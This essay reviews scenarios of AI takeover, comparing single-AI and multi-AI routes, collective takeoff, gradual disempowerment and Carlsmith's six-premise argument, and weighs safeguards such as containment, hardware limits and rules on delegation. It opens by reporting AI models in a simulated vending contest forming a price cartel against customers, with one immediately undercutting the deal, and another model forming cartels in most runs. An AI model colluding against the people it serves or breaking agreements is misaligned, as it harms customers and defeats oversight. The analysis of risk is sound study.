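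The most vivid evidence of collusion comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety by having models run simulated vending machine businesses. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed on the same San Francisco street for a simulated year. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that they could email each other under pseudonyms. In TechCrunch's account, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), all three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

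Some models collude more readily than others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors did. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the later Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. These were all games about money, and the July contest was a single round. Still, models from competing companies reached an agreement at their customers' expense, which failed because one of the models cheated.

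### Playing AIs against each other

Some people have hoped that AIs with conflicting goals would keep each other in check, so that humanity could play one off against another. Sotala found this "highly unobvious", because conflict between the AIs might harm people too. If the AIs were superintelligent, Sotala thought they would be more likely to manipulate humans than to be manipulated by them.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are tentatively more hopeful about a world with many AIs than one controlled by a single AI. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome when one AI ends up in control. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. They concede that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" if the AIs fought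 for long.

The calculation works only if the AIs' values vary independently. A million copies of four models amount to four independent draws at most, and probably fewer, because the companies train their models in similar ways. *The Pando Problem*, an essay named after a grove of some 47,000 genetically identical aspens that share one root system, argues that people who want to set AIs against each other must first know which AIs are separate players. Otherwise the contest may be only staged, like a fencing match between one person's two hands. The essay adds that similar AIs might coordinate without communicating, if each takes its own choice as evidence of what the others will do. The newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' single games did not coordinate this way even with copies of themselves, though an AI that knew for certain it was facing a copy might choose differently.

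The commenters under Sotala's 2016 post disagreed about checks and balances between AIs. One thought the idea came from experience with people, who are corrupted by power, and that an AI with absolute power would not necessarily become a tyrant. This commenter added that the additional AIs might have worse values than the first, and that two of them might start an arms race like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another replied that there are dangers besides corruption, since whoever builds an all-powerful AI has to solve a very difficult problem correctly on the first attempt, and that checks and balances leave some room for mistakes.

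One commenter also proposed keeping people at the points where specialised AIs connect, so that the AIs could not merge into a single system. Sotala answered that humans would slow such a system down and put it at a disadvantage against more autonomous competitors, but that the arrangement could work if there were fewer AIs. The commenter thought the law might require human involvement, as with autopilots, and expected that there would be few of the most powerful AIs in any case.

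## What does the distinction change in risk analysis?

If disaster can come by several routes, a critic who rules out one of them still leaves the risk from the others. That risk depends on how likely each remaining route is and on whether the routes tend to occur together.

### Adding up the routes

Suppose, for illustration, that three routes each have a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three catastrophes is 0.95³, or about 85.7 per cent, so the total risk is about 14.3 per cent. If a safeguard closes one route completely, the other two still leave a risk of about 9.8 per cent. But if the three catastrophes always occur together, the total risk is only 5 per cent, and closing one route does not reduce it.

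Sotala's routes to takeover are not independent. The three kinds of individual takeoff, for instance, can reinforce one another, and most routes seem to require that the AIs have goals that conflict with human interests. Suppose the chance of such goals is 25 per cent and that, given them, each of three routes has an independent 20 per cent chance of succeeding. Each route alone carries a 5 per cent risk, and the three together carry a 12.2 per cent risk. Closing one route would lower the total to 9 per cent, while work on AIs' goals that halved the chance of such goals would lower it to 6.1 per cent.

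A long list of routes doesn't show that any of them is likely. Three routes that each have a one-in-a-million chance add up to about three in a million. Lists can also mislead, because people tend to give an event a higher probability when they judge its parts separately. For example, people who estimate the chances of dying from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes often reach a higher sum than people who estimate the chance of dying from natural causes as a whole.

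### An argument that covers one AI or many

Splitting an argument into steps that must all hold can have the opposite effect. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds a case from six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AIs that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion.
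2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. AIs that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than AIs that sometimes do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the AIs in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

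Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Because this estimate multiplies six probabilities, small changes in each make a large difference to the result. For example, using figures that are not Carlsmith's, if each premise had a probability of 60 per cent given the ones before it, the result would be 4.7 per cent, and at 70 per cent each it would be 11.8 per cent.

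Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the overall estimate. They may also fail to assume that the earlier premises are true when judging a later one. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, one critic expected that splitting the argument into six claims would make the estimate too low for these reasons. Carlsmith tried to counter the bias by restating the argument with fewer premises, but pointed out that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen.

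The figure is also a lower bound, because AIs could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* quoted Carlsmith as willing to add a percentage point or two for such cases, but still thought Carlsmith was far too confident that nothing would go wrong.

Carlsmith's conjunctive argument allows for many AIs as well as one. Its fifth premise is about what power-seeking AIs do in total, and many of them could compete with each other while shutting people out. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have little power even though no single human rules the world. When readers suggested that the argument assumed a fairly slow takeoff, Carlsmith answered that it was meant to cover both fast and slow takeoffs, and one AI or many.

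Showing that no single AI could take over does not refute Carlsmith's argument. The number of AIs matters more for deciding what to do about the risk.

### Safeguards for different routes

Containment is a safeguard against escape. Sotala thought a cautious design might work by combining outside monitoring with an AI motivated to stay contained. But containment doesn't help if people release an AI on purpose. A person close to death, or a government losing a war, might free a dangerous AI because a small chance of rescue is better than none. A designer might come to see the AI as something like a child and think it deserves freedom. And if one group contains its AI, that achieves little if another group later frees its own.

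Containment also fails if people do what the AI recommends. One of Sotala's examples is a robot that detects hidden snipers and points them out to soldiers. Soldiers who have learned to trust the robot are in effect carrying out its orders, so giving it a gun would only remove the formality of having a person pull the trigger.

Limits on hardware would reduce the number of AIs and so slow an AI economy of the kind Hall imagined. An AI might get around the limits by renting computers or hacking into them, but it would find it hard to make its own chips because, as Carlsmith notes, a chip factory costs billions of dollars. However, strict limits could leave one developer without serious rivals, so a measure against collective takeoff might make it easier for a single AI to dominate.

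The rules relevant to the gradual shift in power govern which decisions people may hand over to AIs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AIs' autonomy in some fields, and restricting their right to own assets or take part in markets. The restrictions on ownership and trade would also hinder collective takeoff, because AIs that cannot own or sell anything would struggle to form an economy.

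Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the rules, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least power.

Some recent regulation, including California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires individual developers to assess the risk of losing control of AI. This approach suits crucial capabilities such as hacking, because a company can test its own model for them. It is less suited to collective takeoff, where the danger comes from interactions between many companies' AIs, which no single developer can test.

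Sotala was cautious about recommending safeguards against a major strategic advantage (MSA). A reader of the 2018 summary asked what people should do with the tenth of their safety resources devoted to an MSA, if an MSA was 10 per cent likely and a decisive advantage 90 per cent. Sotala assumed that useful measures existed but found it hard to say which, because so much depended on the state of society and on how the technology turned out. For instance, if many corporations began to run their daily business with early forms of AGI, regulation might help, but it would have to get many details right.

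This is a weakness in an argument meant partly to help people choose safeguards. Still, people can choose some safeguards without knowing the scenario in advance. Better protection against pathogens, for example, would help against any AI or human attacker that used them.

### How later writers divided the scenarios

By 2021, writers on AI risk had described many kinds of takeover. Three questions are enough to tell seven of the best-known ones apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI or several end up in control, and what is wrong with the AIs' goals. Developers may have trained the AIs to pursue the wrong objective, or the AIs may have picked up some other goal during training.

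| Scenario | Sudden jump? | AIs in control | Problem with the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | Either kind |
| Flash economy | Yes, over several months | Several | Wrong objective: production and exchange |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | No | Many | Wrong objective: measures such as reported crime |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | No | Many | Wrong objective: making the world look good to people |
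| Production web | No | Many | Wrong objective: output |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | No | Many | Some other goal picked up in training |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | No | One | Either kind |

Sotala's work partly inspired this scheme, but it has no separate category for the source of the AIs' power. In the soft takeoff scenario, many AIs work throughout the economy until one of them buys more hardware, pulls ahead and defeats the rest. The table lists this scenario under one AI, although it begins much like Sotala's gradual shift.

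The flash economy is closer to collective takeoff. Its AIs each run a different industry, exchange goods and agree to divide the Earth and space to avoid conflict. Unlike the members of Hall's community, each AI is already superintelligent.

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed leading researchers in AI safety and governance at around the same time. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various causes were. On average, the researchers gave 16 per cent to the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. They gave a combined 34 per cent to the two scenarios in AI researcher Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", which involve many AIs. They gave 26 per cent to war and misuse, and 25 per cent to other causes.

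These figures reflect what researchers believed before today's AI agents existed, and they don't measure how likely the researchers thought a catastrophe was. They do support Sotala's complaint about focusing on one scenario, since the researchers placed most of the risk in other scenarios.

Christiano's two stories are weaker evidence for collective takeoff because neither depends on AIs trading with each other. In the first, AIs pursue goals that people can easily measure, and human goals gradually lose influence without any AI having to plan to seize power. In the second, AIs do seek power, and take it during a crisis such as a war or a major cyberattack.

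Trade is central to the production web, a scenario by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. Kulveit and colleagues quote a version that Critch published with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2023. Companies automate to work faster, and then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals close faster. Eventually these companies can supply one another with everything they need, and no longer have a commercial reason to protect people. In the 2021 version, they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need to survive.

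This is essentially Hall's argument about speed applied to companies, and it matches collective takeoff better than the other later accounts do. It is enough that the AIs maximise output and that competition rewards them for it. They don't need to want power for its own sake.

When Critch presented the idea in 2021, Sotala commented that the 2018 chapter had already described both a community of trading AIs that gradually gained control of society and the competitive pressure to give AIs more autonomy. Sotala's claim to have come first is fair, although the comment blurs the chapter's distinction between collective takeoff and a gradual shift in power.

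Critch also gives this kind of outcome a far higher probability than Carlsmith gives the catastrophe in the six premises. In a 2024 statement quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, Critch gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result, with most of the risk falling between 2030 and 2040. When estimates differ this much, which one is right matters more than whether the routes are independent.

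### Losing power when no AI seeks it

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without AIs coordinating to take it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator's soldiers can refuse an order. If AIs take over this work, much of the pressure to serve people disappears. States that live off oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

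If governments taxed AI companies to support the people who lost their jobs, those people would depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on them for its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's security would then rest entirely on the government continuing to act in their interest.

*Gradual Disempowerment* matches Sotala's gradual shift in power rather than collective takeoff, since the AIs need not trade with each other. Sotala worried that AIs in charge of large parts of society might not remain docile forever, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* people as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI remained docile and did what its owner asked. Better control over AIs' goals would therefore not rule out this loss of influence, however much it helped with the other routes to AI takeover.

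*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. In the decisive case, a superintelligent AI abruptly causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh's example of an accumulative catastrophe takes place in 2040. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can break into many household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

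None of the AIs in this story has to seek power, and people deliberately misuse some of them. The AIs also don't end up in charge, so the story is neither a collective takeoff nor a gradual shift in power. It shares with Sotala's work the idea behind the MSA, that AI can cause a catastrophe without dominating the world.

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, separate bodies would watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. These bodies would have to recognise when the combined damage was approaching a critical threshold, but Kasirzadeh leaves open where such thresholds lie.

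Hall's AI economy doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it would take years to grow but could change its behaviour within minutes. Regulators looking for accumulating damage might see nothing wrong until that change.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual accounts leave out social conflict. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe how each problem makes the next worse, but according to Jedlička they ignore the reactions that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs or their influence may organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection against AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

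Jedlička expects that people may react strongly before very advanced AI exists. If enough people believe it is coming, their response could redirect or stop its development, making the prediction self-defeating. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", as distinct from a technological one.

Jedlička's criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is only partly fair. They do ask why people would not notice the problem and stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make revolts harder. Jedlička's examples are mixed evidence, since the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that the gradual scenarios might unfold as described for a long time before any unrest began.

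Carlsmith also expects people to react, but he gives examples both for and against this. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and people have refrained from cloning humans. By contrast, climate change is still getting worse, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about the problem by the 1980s. Many separate actors profit from continuing, as they would in a gradual shift of power to AIs.

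Resistance would not reduce all the risks equally. A gradual shift in power gives people years to object, although they also become more dependent on the AIs each year. An intelligence explosion might leave them no time. In a collective takeoff, people would have to act while the AI economy was still small and needed human customers, but that is also when it would be most useful to them and seem least threatening.
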